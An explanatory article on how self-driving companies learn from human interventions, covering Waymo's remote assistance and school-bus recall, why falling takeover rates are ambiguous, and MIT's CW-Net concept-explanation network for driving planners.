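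Waymo's robotaxis have nobody at the wheel, but a car that cannot resolve a situation can ask a remote employee, who may pick a lane or draw a path for it. Drago Anguelov, a Waymo vice president, said in a 2021 talk that machine learning benefits from being combined with expert knowledge, because handling cases with almost no examples is an open research problem. In December 2025, the company claimed that its learned components exchange internal features and that training can send error signals through all of them. It also described a training procedure that needs no takeover, in which an automatic "critic" finds poor driving in the fleet's logs and other models generate better behaviour to train on.

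It is unclear whether or how Waymo uses remote employees' answers in training. Vishay Nihalani, who directs product management for Waymo's operations, told ABC News that the company learns from all the scenarios it encounters, but he did not explain how in the remarks that Good Morning America published.

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving AI work from 2017 to 2022, described progress in self-driving as a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. A demonstration that works 90% of the time is the first nine, and he said that each further nine (99%, then 99.9%, and so on) takes about the same amount of work. He estimated that Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there. He also recalled that a nearly perfect ride in a Waymo car around 2014 had made him think the technology was close.

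This is a recollection that doesn't define failure, but it fits a simple calculation. If a car fails once every 100 km, a fleet collects 1,000 failures in 100,000 km. After two more nines of reliability, the car fails once every 10,000 km, and collecting 1,000 failures takes 10 million km. A large fleet can make up for some of this. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). At that rate, a situation that arises once in a million miles would turn up about twice a week, though the company would still have to notice it and find the cause.

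### Waymo and the stopped school buses

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta approached a school bus from a side street. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and drove away along the other side of the bus. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a media report, and judged it likely that similar incidents had happened before.

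Waymo first said that the bus had been blocking a driveway, according to The Truth About Cars' *NHTSA Investigating Waymo Self-Driving Cabs After School Bus Incident*. In December, the company explained the general problem more fully in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had long had a feature to keep them out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how they predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was holding the bus up and drove on to clear the way.

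The car behaved dangerously here only because the feature, which had been harmless with the old predictions, acted on the new ones. An engineer who looked only at the car's path might have blamed the detection of the lights or the stop arm.

The cars had no human driver to take over, so the evidence came from Waymo's own monitoring, press video, traffic citations and cameras on the buses. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October and changed the software so that the cars no longer prioritised keeping out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus. The company installed the update on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

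The repair resembles raising the braking threshold when the distance estimate is wrong, since it changes how the car acts on a prediction but may leave the prediction unchanged. That is easy to defend here, because the car must wait regardless of what the bus driver intends. But if the predictions are still wrong, they could cause problems elsewhere, such as when the car is waiting behind a city bus. Waymo did not say in the report whether it also changed the predictions, which parts are learned, or whether it retrained anything. The case therefore shows that a fleet was corrected, but not necessarily that the correction involved learning.

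### Incidents after the fix

The Austin Independent School District in Texas (Austin ISD) counted 19 violations in the school year up to November 2025, about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. Some of the cars involved may still have had the old software, because the installation took until 17 November. On 24 November, Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had developed a fix and would file a recall.

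By mid-January the district's count had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. That is five more in about seven weeks, or 0.7 a week. If we exclude two weeks for the winter holidays, it is roughly one a week. Either rate may be an improvement on the earlier 1.5 a week, but the numbers are small, and the amount of Waymo traffic near buses may have changed too.

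One of the January incidents had a quite different cause from the one in the recall report. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, reconstructs it from video:

1. On 12 January, a Waymo car without passengers was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children in Austin.
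2. The car sent a question to remote assistance, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals.
3. An employee in Michigan answered "No", although the red lights were flashing and the stop arms were out.
4. The car drove past the bus.

So the car responded correctly at first, and a human correction led it to make a mistake. If Waymo trained on such answers, this one would teach the network to treat flashing lights as inactive. To avoid this, a training pipeline would have to check the remote employee's answer against the bus's video, much as methods that learn from takeovers try to filter out unnecessary ones. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause of this incident or the similar ones.

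Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo believed its November update had made the cars better than human drivers in these situations. The cars could be better and still commit many violations, since five other vehicles also passed the bus on 12 January. According to The Independent, Waymo also worked with the district to collect data on the buses' light patterns. This suggests that it wanted to improve, or at least check, how the cars recognise the lights, which is a different problem from the one it had described in the recall because it concerns perception.

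In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

The fact that most incidents came after the fix is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the period after the fix was much longer. If there were 15 incidents in the ten school weeks before the fix and 25 in the 30 school weeks after it, most would have come afterwards even though the weekly rate fell from 1.5 to about 0.8. The real figures are not public. NHTSA marked the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post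 based on the filing. A lack of citations is also weak evidence, since the first event Waymo traced to the fault did not lead to one.

The later incidents show that the November update didn't end the problem, but the change of priority may still have worked, because a wrong answer from remote assistance or a missed light would produce the same illegal pass. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* notes that NHTSA's query is meant to identify the causes. Until it does, nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the company fixed the right part of the system.

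Two other Waymo recalls show that a company can correct a fleet without first changing how it drives. In one, the software could let cars drive into standing water on faster roads, and NHTSA (2026) lists tighter weather limits and updated maps as the interim remedy. In the other, cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways, and NHTSA describes an interim restriction on freeway driving, with a software update to follow. Such restrictions protect people quickly, but they also reduce the number of logged failures without changing the driving policy.

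### Why takeovers become rarer

For a car with a driver on board, a falling takeover rate has the same ambiguity. The rate can be written as

R = N × f × w + u,

where N is the number of difficult situations per 1,000 km, f is the share that the software handles badly, w is the share of those errors in which the driver takes over, and u is the number of needless takeovers. The numbers below are invented, with u fixed at 0.4.

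| | N | f | w | Takeovers per 1,000 km | Errors the driver does not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10 | 20% | 90% | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Better software | 10 | 10% | 90% | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Less watchful driver | 10 | 20% | 45% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Easier route | 5 | 20% | 90% | 1.3 | 0.1 |

All three changes cut takeovers by about 40%. But with the less watchful driver, uncorrected errors become more than five times as frequent. A developer who trained on this driver's log would have fewer corrections and would treat more bad driving as acceptable.

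Drivers become less watchful over time. In 2020, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, working with MIT, reported on 20 volunteers who drove a car with driver assistance for a month. Those whose car could keep itself centred in its lane were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the start. These signs included using a phone and taking both hands off the wheel. The sample is small, and looking away does not always mean missing an error. Still, owners keep their cars for much longer than a month, so a fall in takeovers over the first year of ownership could easily result from drivers watching less closely.

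Needless takeovers can also become more or less frequent. A new owner may brake whenever the car seems slow to react, then stop doing so once familiar with it. The takeover rate then falls because the driver has learned what the car will do, which is a benefit but not an improvement in the software. An update that changes how the car drives may raise the rate until drivers get used to it.

Official disengagement reports have these problems and others. For years, California required companies that tested automated cars with a safety driver to report disengagements annually. A disengagement counted if the technology failed or safety required the driver to take over, so companies had to judge which takeovers to report. One company may also test in city centres and another on quiet suburban roads. The reports are therefore a poor basis for ranking companies, and they omit errors that the safety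 driver missed. They can help show what kinds of failure a company has encountered. If the routes, driver instructions and counting rules stay the same, they can also support a cautious comparison between two versions of one company's software.

Separating these explanations requires other measurements. Cameras facing the driver can help estimate w, and a breakdown by road type and traffic can help with N. The most direct test of f is to run the old and new software on the same reconstructed scenes. Driverless cars have no takeover rate, and requests for remote assistance have a similar weakness as a measure, since fewer requests may mean that the car is more capable or that it is more confident in its mistakes.

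### A network that names its concepts

Even an attentive driver may be wrong about why the car did something. Kenny, Tomov and Shah (2024), from MIT and the robotaxi company Motional, designed the concept-wrapper network (CW-Net) to help with this. CW-Net reports the concepts behind a planner's decision, such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle", while the car drives. The work appeared in *Nature* in September 2026.

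The researchers freeze the original planner and insert a classifier into the middle of it. The classifier turns the planner's internal features into scores for each concept. The last part of the planner then has to use these concepts when it chooses a trajectory. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the training data contained 130 million labelled examples, and the team also trained CW-Net to imitate the original planner's decisions so that the car would drive as before.

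In CW-Net, the decision passes through the concepts, whereas the written reasoning of many vision-language-action models may have little influence on the path. The researchers therefore call CW-Net's explanations causally faithful. The argument is sound for the combined network, but it applies to the original planner only as far as CW-Net reproduces that planner's decisions. A faithful explanation can also misdescribe the road, because if the classifier wrongly detects a stopped vehicle, that concept may still correctly explain why the car braked.

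In one test on a private track, the car stopped unexpectedly. The safety driver blamed a traffic cone, but CW-Net's output indicated stopped vehicles. The team removed the cone to test the two explanations, and the car's behaviour supported CW-Net's. If the driver's account had gone into a takeover log, engineers might have collected more examples of cones without addressing the real cause.

A second case is more worrying because the car appeared to drive correctly. It repeatedly stopped near a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed the planner had taken the cyclist into account. According to MIT News, the model was not properly configured to detect the cyclist and had planned a path that would have caused a collision, but a separate emergency braking system stopped the car. A driver who trusted the car might never have taken over, in which case Expert Intervention Learning or Ren and colleagues'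 scorer would have treated the approach as good driving. Training on takeovers might also have been the wrong fix, since the fault was in the configuration.

Concepts can therefore help engineers narrow down which part is at fault. If the reported concept is false, engineers should look at perception or the classifier. If the concept is right but the path is bad, the last part of the planner is the more likely cause. If the path is bad but the car still stops, another system has stopped it. Engineers could also change a concept score by hand to see whether the path changes.

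There is better evidence that explanations help people predict a car's behaviour than that they help engineers repair it. Explanations helped safety drivers on the track anticipate what the car would do, and they helped ordinary participants in online studies based on recorded driving in Las Vegas. None of these tests measured whether engineers fixed faults faster or chose better training data. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* also reports, citing the project's own page, that the team tested only one type of planner in a small number of scenarios and that explanations may distract the driver.

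CW-Net's explanations are also limited to concepts that someone has labelled. In Waymo's case, "school bus ahead" would have been correct even as the car drove off. Engineers would have learned why it drove off only if the list had also included something like "blocking a priority vehicle", which they might not have thought to add until after the first incident.
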